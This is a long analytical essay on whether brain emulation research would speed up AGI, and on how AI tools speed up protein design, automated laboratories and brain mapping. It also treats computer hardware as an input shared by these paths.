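People who are more hopeful about emulation usually propose a shortcut. They might model one neuron or one small circuit very well and repeat the model across the brain, or they might leave out most of the molecular detail, on the grounds that thought depends on a higher level of organisation. Both shortcuts could well work, but they make emulation easier by replacing the brain with a simpler description of it, which an AI engineer can reuse much more easily than a catalogue of molecules. A published model of one circuit that works for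 the whole cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would be especially useful to AI engineers.

Another shortcut is to fill the gaps with machine learning. If researchers cannot measure how some neurons behave, they can adjust the unknown parts of the model until it performs a task or its outputs match an animal's behaviour. They have already done this for parts of the fruit fly's brain. Researchers will be more tempted to do it for the human brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, predicts that recordings of individual neurons across the human brain will remain out of reach, probably permanently, for physical and ethical reasons.

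Critics object that this kind of training finds whatever works, which may differ from what a human brain does. It is easier to measure whether a system is useful than whether it works internally as a person does. They imagine an emulation that passes for the original for thirty seconds and then drifts as nonhuman learning methods begin to shape its thoughts. Filling gaps this way makes the system more capable but does little to make it more human, which weakens the reason for preferring emulation. It also shows AI companies that they can get a stronger system by taking the parts already recovered from brains and training the rest.

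A project could try to avoid the problem by modelling only the brain's fast electrical signals and not how it learns. It would then have little to offer an AI company. But its emulation could not acquire new concepts or lasting memories, and critics think it would be about as useful as existing language models. The knowledge needed to build a more useful emulation is largely the same knowledge that would help AI companies.

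### Why the research might do harm until it nearly succeeds

The critics think a finished emulation would have roughly human values, and that it might make itself more intelligent and help people through the dangers of AGI. They think this would probably be worth trying despite the large risks. But they object to partial progress, because they roughly estimate that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way to an emulation would do net harm, and that most projects that make real progress will stop in that range.

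A simple calculation shows what this claim depends on. Suppose a project makes real progress and has a probability *q* of finishing an emulation before anyone builds AGI. The partial results speed up AGI whether or not the project finishes, and that does harm *H*. A finished emulation brings a benefit *B*. The project is worthwhile only if

*qB* > *H*

If the benefit is five times the harm, *q* must be above 20%, but if it is a thousand times the harm, a *q* of 1% is more than enough. The claim that research does harm by default therefore holds only if *q* is low and *H* is substantial.

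There is little dispute about *q*. Even djbinder, who disagrees with the critics about the harm, *H*, sees essentially no overlap between the dates people expect for AGI and for emulation. djbinder thinks *H* is tiny but still concludes that emulation is a poor investment, because it would come too late and would not be much safer than other AI. So a funder who is unpersuaded by the critics still needs a reason to fund emulation.

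The argument also has the odd implication that talented teams are more dangerous than mediocre ones, at least until they are close to finishing. A mediocre project that finds nothing new only wastes money. Critics do not extend the objection to neuroscience in general, because they think ordinary research is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon. They object to emulation projects because the goal requires researchers to look for the dangerous parts.

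They allow for exceptions. An emulation without learning might prove both easy and useful. Some research, such as mapping connections without working out how the brain learns, may do more good than harm. And if a company had already found the brain's learning methods but had not yet turned them into AGI, an emulation project could add little danger, because the company would have those methods anyway, and it might make sense to race to complete the emulation.

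### What AI has taken from neuroscience so far

If brain research sped up AI a great deal, there should be some sign of it by now. djbinder looked for one by sorting the major innovations in deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, by how much neuroscience influenced them. The founding idea, the artificial neural network, began as a simplified model of nerve cells, but later innovations have weaker connections to neuroscience.

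The best example of brain-inspired AI is the convolutional network, a design for recognising images that was partly inspired by studies of the visual cortex. It applies the same small detector at every point of an image by using identical connection strengths everywhere. Brains have no obvious way to keep connection strengths identical, so the design departed from biology from the start.

Another standard example, temporal difference learning, runs in the opposite direction, because AI researchers had the algorithm before neuroscientists found anything like it in the brain. In this method, a program makes repeated predictions of future reward and learns from the change between one prediction and the next. Richard Sutton developed it from behavioural psychology and a branch of mathematics called dynamic programming. Nearly a decade later, in 1997, Wolfram Schultz's work on dopamine showed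 something very similar in the brain, which gave neuroscientists a possible explanation of what dopamine does. Samuel Gershman, whom djbinder cites, argued in 2024 that in most of the usual examples, ideas have flowed mainly from AI to neuroscience.

Many of AI's gains over the past decade have come from more mundane engineering, such as better ways to adjust a network's connections, choose training data and divide work between parts of a model. djbinder finds no influence from neuroscience in these. By a generous count, neuroscience accounts for perhaps 20% of the major innovations in AI's whole history, about 5% of those in the past fifteen years, and almost none in the past five.

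From this record djbinder estimates how much $100 million spent on emulation would speed up AI. Neuroscience as a whole contributes an assumed 3% of AI progress. This is an average over several possibilities, and the single most likely value is zero. The grant is worth about 7% of one year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. So

0.03 × 0.07 ≈ 0.002 years

or a little under a day. The number of years until AGI drops out of the sum. If AGI is further off, the grant is a smaller share of all the neuroscience done by then, but neuroscience also has more AI progress to contribute to, and the two effects cancel.

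The memo also implies a pull fraction. djbinder thinks the same $100 million would bring emulation about a week closer to AGI, so it would move AGI's arrival forward by roughly a tenth as much as emulation's. Both figures are guesses that rest on other guesses, but they illustrate what a weak coupling would look like.

The estimate comes from the memo's appendices, which djbinder says are mostly the work of the AI model Claude and less polished than the rest. The memo also gives inconsistent figures for yearly spending on basic neuroscience, ranging from $0.5 billion to $4 billion. The inconsistency has a limited effect, since the answer is about two days with the lowest figure and about six hours with the highest.

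The 3% figure is more open to doubt. Counting famous ideas does not measure how many years each one saved, and people can reasonably differ over what counts as influence. djbinder also argues for a low figure on the grounds that AI companies spend $100–200 billion a year on research, and would be foolish not to move tens of billions into neuroscience if it were contributing far more than its small share of the money. djbinder concedes that companies neglect slow and speculative research, but that tendency would have to explain a very large mistake in how they spend.

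Progress might also come from one big discovery instead of steady small gains. Perhaps present methods will stall, and the missing insight will be easiest to find by studying the brain. djbinder considers a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years. The expected saving is one year per decade, or 10% of AI progress, which would raise the effect of the grant to about four days at most. djbinder thinks this estimate is generous.

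Critics of emulation research accept that AI has so far taken little from the study of the brain, and they attribute this to neuroscience being hard and not yet very advanced. They argue that any project that came close to a true emulation would, well before that point, have made important knowledge of how the brain works available to others. No past project has come close, so the historical record cannot refute this claim.

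That is a fair answer, but it means that past evidence can neither refute nor support the claim. The claim rests instead on reasoning about what an emulation must contain.

The two sides are partly estimating different things: djbinder considers a single $100 million grant, which would almost certainly leave emulation far off, while the critics consider a project large enough to finish. Max Schons, whose estimate djbinder quotes, puts the cost of the first human emulation at tens of billions of dollars. Even at djbinder's rate of just under a day per $100 million, a $20 billion programme would bring AGI forward by about five months, and by more if the later stages reveal more about learning than the early ones. So even if a small grant does almost no harm itself, the programme it is meant to start may do more.

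### A ten-year attempt to learn from the cortex

Critics fear that brain emulation research will inadvertently lead to brain-inspired AI. In the mid-2010s, IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, pursued such AI deliberately. Its MICrONS programme aimed to reverse-engineer part of the cortex and use the brain's methods of learning to improve machine learning.

John Ngai's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, published by the NIH BRAIN Initiative, describes how researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. They recorded the activity of 76,000 cells while the mouse watched video clips, then removed the tissue and mapped its wiring. Hundreds of people worked on the map, which was released in April 2025 and contains 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The researchers could lay the recordings over the map to see how cells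 fired as well as how they connected.

Ngai writes that the answer to IARPA's question is now "closer to 'yes.'" But the findings he describes are about neuroscience: which types of cell connect to which, how certain cells slow a circuit down, and how the cortex handles visual information. The help to AI that he expects is still to come. He also directs the American government initiative that helped pay for the work, so he has a reason to describe its prospects favourably.

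This case is probably more informative about coupling than a count of old ideas. The sponsor wanted the transfer to happen, the data were of very high quality, and researchers have been able to explore an online version since 2021. If a detailed map of working cortex quickly gave engineers a better learning method, one might expect some sign of it by now. However, the full results are recent, and the programme captured the wiring at one moment, whereas the rules critics worry about most concern how synapses change over hours and days. The programme's record is evidence against the idea that detailed wiring maps soon improve AI, but it is much weaker evidence about a project that has worked out how synapses change during learning.

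### Flourish and the demand for brain algorithms

Private investors are now funding a similar attempt. In June 2026 the startup Flourish raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired. About a fifth came from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Other investors included Lux Capital and GV, an investment arm of Google's parent company. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded Flourish in 2025 with Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who had earlier sold Meta a startup whose technology reads hand gestures from the wrist.

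Flourish wants to build AI that uses far less power. The company estimates that a server-grade graphics card needs about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that by more than a factor of ten. It plans a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes, partly to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that many researchers think are basic units of processing. One of its neuroscientists has described the aim as collecting data at several scales to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Flourish expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it hopes to bring consumer devices a model that can learn continuously.

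The funding shows that published circuit models now have a potential commercial user. Flourish has the staff to understand such a model and a commercial reason to look for one. Until recently, anyone testing the coupling between emulation and AI had to imagine an engineer who would use one. The funding doesn't show that the approach works, since investors often back ideas that fail. One of the investors, Lux Capital, is also not very independent: Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported during the fundraising talks that Reardon is a venture partner there.

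Some companies that don't study brains also want AI that learns as efficiently as a brain. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the lab, founded in late 2025, had raised $1 billion to train AI with less data and computing power, and that its value had quadrupled since January. Whatever methods such a company started with, it would have a use for a learning rule taken from the brain if the rule worked.

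Flourish affects the estimate of coupling in two opposite ways. It makes somebody more likely to use what an emulation project publishes, but it also makes AI companies more likely to get the same knowledge without the project. Suppose Flourish would find a useful learning rule on its own in year 5. An emulation project that publishes the rule in year 3 makes it available two years earlier, and one that publishes it in year 6 makes no difference. Without Flourish, either publication might have given engineers the rule a decade early, or might have gone unnoticed.

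The sums involved make the second effect quite important. djbinder puts worldwide funding for emulation at probably the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At that rate, the field would take more than a decade to spend what Flourish raised in one round, though djbinder expects the rate to rise. A team with a modest emulation grant is unlikely to beat Flourish to a discovery that both are pursuing. Critics reply that one group's dangerous research does not make another's harmless, and that an unusually able emulation team might find something Flourish would miss. They are right that the grant would still add some risk, but it adds less because Flourish is pursuing the same discoveries. Each additional company that took up the search would reduce the added risk further.

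### Could AI companies use the pieces?

A company that wants knowledge from the brain may not be able to use it, because a scanned network may be as hard to interpret as a trained one. Engineers can inspect every connection in an artificial network they built and still struggle to explain how it reaches an answer. A connectome gives them less information, since it leaves out the rules by which the neurons operate. In principle, a snapshot of an animal's cortex could reveal what the animal knows, but language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge. The snapshot would be much less helpful for finding out how the animal learns something new.

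A company might be able to use a piece of brain without understanding it, by copying the piece, connecting it to an AI system and training the whole, but copying neurons in full detail would waste computing power. Similarly, simulating an early video game by modelling each transistor in the machine would take enormous computing power to do something very simple. djbinder compares the computing power needed to simulate a brain accurately with a well-known estimate of what the brain's thinking requires, and finds that the simulation needs about a thousand times more. To close that gap, somebody has to find out which details matter, which requires understanding how the piece works.

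Engineers may be able to get around this too by training a small network to imitate part of an emulation, as they already do with large networks. djbinder thinks this could work for a few seconds of behaviour but is much less confident that it could capture how a person's thoughts and beliefs develop over months. An AI company would only need the copied part to make its own system learn better, which is an easier standard to meet than staying faithful to a person's beliefs.

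Others share the critics' worry about emulation projects but think the critics' argument is too general. They would rather ask what a particular project would measure and what someone could learn from it. Neuroscientists have already published thousands of studies of the cortex's recurring circuits and catalogued gene activity in every type of cell in the mouse cortex. A whole-brain map would cover far more tissue, but might add little to what an engineer could learn from smaller studies about how a single cortical column works. On this view, the critics are trying to protect information that is already mostly public.

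Critics answer that such case-by-case judgements have a poor record. Many people have accepted a small acceleration of AI in return for progress on safety, and critics think the trade usually went badly and that funders failed to predict this. That seems a good reason to demand a specific account of what a project will reveal before funding it, but a weaker reason to refuse to consider the account.

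AI companies may also not need insights from the brain. Evolution had to work with living cells, and much of what a brain computes has nothing to do with abstract thought. djbinder expects AI designed for a purpose to outperform emulated people at nearly all mental work. Recent AI progress has come without neuroscience, and if present methods lead to AGI within a few years, a learning rule from brain research published after that will come too late to speed it up.

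Funders should not take too much comfort from this. If present methods reach AGI soon, emulation research does little to speed it up, but emulation also has no realistic chance of arriving first. If present methods stall, emulation has more time, but AI companies will be looking hard for the sort of new ideas an emulation project might publish. Suppose there is an 80% chance of the first outcome, in which the project saves AI companies no time, and a 20% chance of the second, in which it saves them three years. On average, the project brings AGI forward by about seven months. But anyone who funds emulation in the hope that it will come first is betting on the second outcome, in which the project brings AGI forward by three years.

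## From AI to protein design, automated laboratories and brain mapping

Brain research and the rest of biology gain a good deal from AI, though AI companies may get little from brain research in return. This matters most to people who want superintelligence to arrive before advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology, because each improvement in AI gives biologists better tools, which they can use long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

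How much the tools speed up biology depends on which part of the work they improve. Bioengineers often describe their work as a loop in which they design a molecule or mixture, build it, test it, and learn from the results what to design next. Software can speed up designing and learning, which are mostly thinking and calculation. Building and testing involve waiting for cells to grow, chemicals to react, and sometimes for shared machines to become free.

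Suppose one turn of the loop takes twenty days, with eight for design, ten for building and testing, and two for learning. If AI cut design and learning to nothing, a turn would still take ten days, so the pace would only double. AI might speed up a project further by making each design more likely to work, so that the project needs fewer turns. If the number of turns also fell from ten to two, the whole project would take twenty days instead of two hundred. Robots might also speed up the project by running far more tests in each turn.

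### Protein design

AlphaFold 2, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape a chain of amino acids will fold into. Its predictions were often about as accurate as the results of laboratory work, which had taken months for many proteins. The predictions also help biologists find new proteins. Biologists usually search for new gene-editing enzymes by looking for proteins whose amino acid sequences resemble those of known ones. The Innovative Genomics Institute describes how Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR gene editing, and her colleagues combined AlphaFold 2's predicted structures with older software and found previously unknown enzymes of the Cas13 family.

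Protein design works in the opposite direction, from a desired shape to a sequence. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), Watson, Juergens and colleagues described RFdiffusion, a program trained on known protein structures with random noise added. It starts from noise and refines it step by step into a plausible protein backbone, such as one that fits against a chosen part of a virus. Another program picks amino acids that should fold into that backbone, and researchers check this with AlphaFold 2 before making the protein.

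Watson and colleagues tested fewer than a hundred designs against each of five targets, and 19% of the designs bound. They estimate that this is roughly a hundred times the success rate of their older method. If each design has the same independent chance of binding, then at 19% a laboratory needs eleven designs for a 90% chance that at least one binds. At a hundredth of that rate, it needs about 1,200. Eleven designs fit in a corner of one test plate, so better design also removes most of the building and testing.

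Reported rates have stayed high since then. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (Chai Discovery, 2025) reported 16% for antibodies, which are harder to design. The company made at most twenty designs for each of 52 targets and went from design to laboratory results in under two weeks. Half the targets had at least one hit. If every design had had a 16% chance of success, twenty designs per target would have produced hits for about 97% of targets, so the successes must have clustered on the easier ones. For the others, a team still has to repeat the cycle of design and testing.

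In all these cases, the developers evaluated their own programs and counted binding as success, but a protein that binds may still be useless as a drug. Some designers are aiming for more than binding. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that Doudna's team used a new design platform to make an enzyme, unlike any seen before, that binds and cuts DNA.

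### Proteins as a route to nanotechnology

Protein design also connects biotechnology with molecular nanotechnology. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that people who could design proteins could use them to build machines that hold reactive molecules in exact positions, and so build other things to atomic specifications. He thought machine parts made of protein were clearly possible because cells already contain protein motors, cables and structural supports.

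Nobody at the time could predict how natural proteins fold, which was the obvious objection to designing new ones. Drexler replied that designers don't need this ability, because they can choose among a vast number of sequences and use one that folds predictably into the shape they want. Later developments partly support his argument, though software became good at predicting how natural proteins fold before it became good at designing new ones.

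Today's designed proteins are far from the assembler that Bostrom feared. They bind to a target or speed up one reaction, usually in water. An assembler would have to pick up reactive molecules on instruction and place them one after another, and nobody has shown that proteins can do this with the necessary control. AI may therefore have brought the start of Drexler's route forward by many years, but its end by much less. Still, a funder who wants superintelligence to come before both biotechnology and nanotechnology should not treat those two as independent, since the same design software helps both.

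### An automated laboratory for making proteins

Better designs reduce the number of tests, and robots can make each test cheaper. In an automated laboratory, robots run experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe one such laboratory in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, a language model released in August 2025, to Ginkgo's robots in Boston and used it to look for cheaper recipes for cell-free protein synthesis.

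Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Technicians grow bacteria, break them open and collect the molecular machinery in a mixture called lysate. They add DNA that encodes the wanted protein, along with amino acids, salts and a source of energy. The ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict, so finding a good recipe takes many trials.

GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, with 78 recipes on each plate and four copies of each recipe. A checking program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots mixed the ingredients, usually kept them at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed, since the test protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 then analysed the yields, wrote notes on its findings and designed the next round. Over six months, 29,527 recipes were tested on 480 plates in six rounds. Only two of the plates had fundamental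 design flaws.

The protein cost $422 a gram with the cheapest recipe, 40% less than the $698 a gram with the best published recipe, by Olsen and colleagues (2025). The yield also rose by 27%, to 3.04 grams per litre.

The two companies measured the cost and yield themselves and compared them with the figures that Olsen and colleagues had published for their own recipe. The record result came from small tubes that the team tested by hand. The same recipe yielded only about a tenth as much protein in the robots' plates.

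It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Lysate and DNA made up over 90% of the older recipe's cost, and its other ingredients together cost only about $145 per litre. The cost per litre fell by about $390, so most of the saving must have come from the lysate and DNA. The new recipe uses less of both, but Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed those amounts in advance. The higher yield is easier to credit to GPT-5, but staff had improved the lysate and DNA before the best rounds, and had given GPT-5 internet access and Olsen and colleagues' paper.

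The project took six months, although its six incubations would have taken only five days if all the plates in each round had run at once. Ginkgo's staff needed time to write the robots' protocols, reformulate ingredients that clumped or dispensed badly, buy new chemicals that GPT-5 had specified, and prepare lysate from bacteria that first had to grow. Incubations stretched to as long as 30 hours when other users kept the laboratory busy. Chemistry limits how short some of these delays can get, but most of them would shrink with more staff, more robots and practice; the last three rounds took only two months.

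OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that experienced people had to improve protocols and handle reagents. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory gel showed six and a more sensitive test detected nine. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. Still, a team with hundreds of AI-designed proteins needs a cheap way to make them without growing cells for each one. Smith and colleagues suggest using the method for this, in which case cheaper synthesis makes AI protein design more valuable.

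### When the software misreads the results

An automated laboratory helps only if its software reads the results correctly. This was easy for GPT-5 because the protein was fluorescent, so a brighter well meant more protein. The task was harder at the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where robots mix and heat powders to make new inorganic materials and software identifies the products from how they scatter X-rays. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

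Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each of the A-Lab's claimed products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable and that the predictions assumed each element keeps to its own positions in the crystal. In real materials, elements often share positions. About two thirds of the claimed discoveries were probably already known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

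The robots had worked quickly, but the mistakes were in predicting and learning, the steps that AI was supposed to speed up. Counting experiments or claimed discoveries may therefore badly overstate how much AI advances a science. A better measure is the number of results that hold up when people outside the project check them.

### Novices with and without AI

Most laboratory work still depends on human hands, and AI may affect it quite differently. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that model a procedure in virology. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind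 and OpenAI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

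People with language models did tend to get further before they stopped. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of them succeeded than of people without the models. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong answers in a task that required them to analyse genetic sequences. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show the hand movements involved.

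The trial is good evidence that a model's high scores on written biology tests don't directly lead to success in the lab. It is weaker evidence about the pace of biotechnology as a whole, because most of the advanced work is done by skilled people, who already know how to handle cells and can spot a model's mistakes. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and later ones may help novices more.

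### Whose discovery was it?

The claims for AI are much bolder in searching data, which requires no manual work. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that the company's AI model Claude had made a biological discovery with only high-level direction from its scientists. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a family of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA copies of RNA, in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for each enzyme is next to a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long.

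According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 copies of Claude searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. Anthropic estimates that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes since he first came across them in 2022, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. By his account, a company he advised filed a patent application covering them in 2023. His group had not published its findings, but he had shared drafts and data with Claude while using it to write code and edit manuscripts. He wondered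 whether Anthropic had trained later models on that material.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also said that Claude's main contribution was noticing the row of RNA units and a partner protein, but Rodríguez Mestre says his group had found those more than a year before. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that he had no proof Claude had used his data and thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew of the enzymes and steered the search towards them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* likewise found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work.

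Outsiders cannot settle the dispute over credit without a closer look at what Claude did. For estimating coupling, though, the dispute matters less than how much sooner biologists got the knowledge. A group in Copenhagen already had it and had told other specialists about it. So even if Claude found the enzymes unaided, the knowledge became public sooner only by however long the group would have taken to publish.

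Anthropic's search took less than a day, but the work has not been peer reviewed, and nobody at the company has determined what the enzymes do. Rodríguez Mestre's group spent years on that kind of question, with Claude's help for much of that time. He told the New York Times that Claude had completely changed how he did science. Everyday help like this with code and writing is much less newsworthy than a discovery, but many more laboratories can use it, and it may well account for more of AI's total effect.

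### Tracing neurons

AI has removed one very large cost of brain mapping, and most of the remaining work is physical. A neuron's branches are so fine that researchers usually need electron microscopes to follow them. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to prepare and image the tissue. Machines can cut it into sections about a thousandth as thick as a hair and photograph each one. Or they can photograph the surface of a block, shave off the top layer and photograph the new surface, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times.

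The next step is to follow each branch from image to image. People once did this by hand, and the first roundworm map took a decade. Neural networks now do most of it. They learn to recognise cell membranes and synapses from images that people have labelled, then mark out the neurons in new images. In 2021 researchers completed a set of eight worm maps after two years of work, which Jain and Lichtman count as a forty-fold speed-up.

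But the software can break one neuron into pieces or join two into one, and people have to find and repair these errors. This proofreading accounted for about 95% of the cost of the fruit fly map, according to Balwit in *Barcoding Brains*. Proofreading gets harder in larger animals. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons puts the time at 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for some mouse neurons.

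PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, now does much of the proofreading. Its neural network learned from thousands of neurons that people had checked. When the software proposes to join two fragments, the network scores how much the result looks like a real neuron, with plausible branches and curves. Schons reports that PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. If the factor of 80 held for the whole brain, proofreading would cost about $90–260 million, and the total would fall from at least $7 billion to about $290–560 million. After that, even perfect software would save less than half of the remaining cost. Imaging would still require 20 electron microscopes running around the clock for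 about five years.

Those microscopes cost a million dollars or more each and need rooms free of vibration. Cutting can destroy tissue at the edge of a slice, which makes it harder to match a branch with its continuation in the next slice. AI can sometimes repair or work around a poor image, but it cannot make the tissue absorb a stain faster.

The most promising ways to speed up imaging come from new chemistry. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a polymer that swells, enlarging its structures enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. E11 Bio, a non-profit research group, combines this with protein "barcodes". Harmless modified viruses carry the barcodes into the brain, where each neuron makes its own random combination, and dyed antibodies reveal the combinations as colours. Software can trace a coloured branch much more easily than a grey one. E11 Bio hopes to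 map a mouse brain in five years for $100 million. If it succeeds, AI will be only part of the reason. The method also still requires repeated staining and washing.

Recording from living neurons, which an emulation also needs, is further behind. Researchers needed years and hundreds of attempts to record 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish and then scan the same brain. Jain and Lichtman hope that AI can estimate some missing properties, such as synapse strength, from sparse recordings combined with a full map. That would save a great deal of laboratory work, though critics of emulation distrust this kind of estimate.

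Schons expects AI to help enormously in some places but doubts that the gains will multiply across a process with dozens of steps, each dependent on the one before. Chemistry and physics limit the speed of many steps, and people take years to learn the skills involved. His reasoning also suggests that emulation would still take some time after AGI arrived. This is discouraging for a foundation that wants emulation first, because the foundation would have to pay for the slow steps itself.

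### Keeping biotechnology behind AI

AI develops in stages, and biologists can use the early systems before superintelligence exists. They immediately put AlphaFold 2 to work, though it could do little except predict the shapes of proteins, and did the same with GPT-5, which was nowhere near a superintelligence. Speeding up AI so that superintelligence comes before dangerous biotechnology therefore also speeds up biotechnology, while it is still undecided which will come first.

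Suppose a dangerous biotechnology would arrive in year 18 and superintelligence in year 20, but a push to speed up AI brings superintelligence forward to year 15. If the better AI developed along the way also brings the biotechnology forward to year 17, superintelligence arrives first, as intended. If it brings the biotechnology forward to year 14, the biotechnology still arrives first, and the world has less time to prepare for either.

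Which of these is more realistic depends on what is holding the biotechnology back. If it is mainly a lack of good designs, AI's pull could be strong, because teams already need to make and test far fewer proteins than before. If it is mainly a lack of laboratory skill, the trial with novices suggests a weaker pull, at least from the models of 2025. Much also depends on who would build the dangerous thing, since a well-equipped company can already combine design software with robots, while a person working alone lacks both the robots and the experience. AI developers could also weaken the pull, for instance by withholding some biological data from their models.

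The same software may also help produce the vaccines and diagnostics that Bostrom wanted sooner, so someone who counts only its dangerous uses will overstate the harm of speeding up AI.

But laboratory work may not always be slow enough to keep biotechnology behind. A 20-hour incubation is hard to shorten, but most of the six months that OpenAI and Ginkgo spent went on things that money and practice can shorten. Companies are now paying to shorten them because, once AI has made design cheap, they most need faster building and testing.

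## Computer hardware as an input to every path

Computing power is the broadest shared input among the technologies whose order people have tried to choose. A faster computer chip helps people working on almost any advanced technology, whereas a robot that mixes chemicals is no use to an AI company.

Each path uses computer hardware differently. To train an AI system, a company repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, and most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. A brain simulation moves every neuron forward by a fraction of a millisecond, works out which have fired, and passes on their signals. A molecular simulation calculates the forces between molecules, moves them slightly, and repeats. Reconstructing a brain's wiring from images relies mostly on neural networks, so it runs well on the chips companies buy for AI.

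One machine can do several of these jobs. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, contains 23,536 NVIDIA chips that each combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. That count comes from *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), a paper on training AI on large shared machines. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* lists other projects on JUPITER, including a cell-level map of the human brain and a simulation of the whole Earth's climate.

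Computing power can also substitute for understanding, so a crude method on a huge computer may do as well as a clever method on a small one. For example, a team that doesn't know which details of a neuron matter can simulate it as several connected compartments instead of a single point, which takes roughly 100 times as much computation.

Simulating the molecules inside a synapse might replace some of the destructive experiments that would show how synapses change. Those experiments might cost $30–100 per measurement, while a simulated measurement would cost between $20,000 and $2 million at current prices. Each simulated measurement might be worth 10 to 100 experiments, because it records the whole process and not just the final moment. Even so, computing would have to get much cheaper, or the algorithms much better, before researchers chose simulation over the laboratory.

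### When a shared input changes the order

A shared input changes the order of arrival only through the difference between the years it saves on each path. If a hardware advance brings AI forward by *a* years and emulation by *e* years, then

increase in AI's lead over emulation = *a* − *e*

In a hypothetical case, AI is due in year 15 and emulation in year 20. A new kind of chip speeds up AI by two years but emulation by only half a year, so they arrive in years 13 and 19.5. Both technologies come sooner, and AI's lead grows from 5 years to 6.5. If emulation had originally been due in year 14, the same chip would have reversed the order.

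If a new chip made both technologies arrive two years earlier, the gap between them would stay the same, but people would have two years less to prepare for whichever came first.

The invented numbers favour AI because faster chips help a path most when little else is holding it up. AI companies can use nearly all the computing power they can afford, but emulation has other bottlenecks. Tracing the neurons in a complete set of human brain images might take one NVIDIA H100, an AI chip released in 2022, between 30 and 300 years. Spread over many chips, that work would cost about $0.5–5 million, while the microscopes and physical work for the scan might cost $4 billion, so free chips would hardly change the total. Cheaper storage would help more, since keeping one brain's compressed images in the cloud for a year might cost $2.4 billion, though a project that bought its own equipment could pay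 a fraction of that.

### Is faster hardware bad on balance?

Bostrom thinks faster computer hardware probably makes machine intelligence more dangerous. As Grace summarises his case in *Superintelligence 27*, faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control it. It also lets people build machine intelligence by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built.

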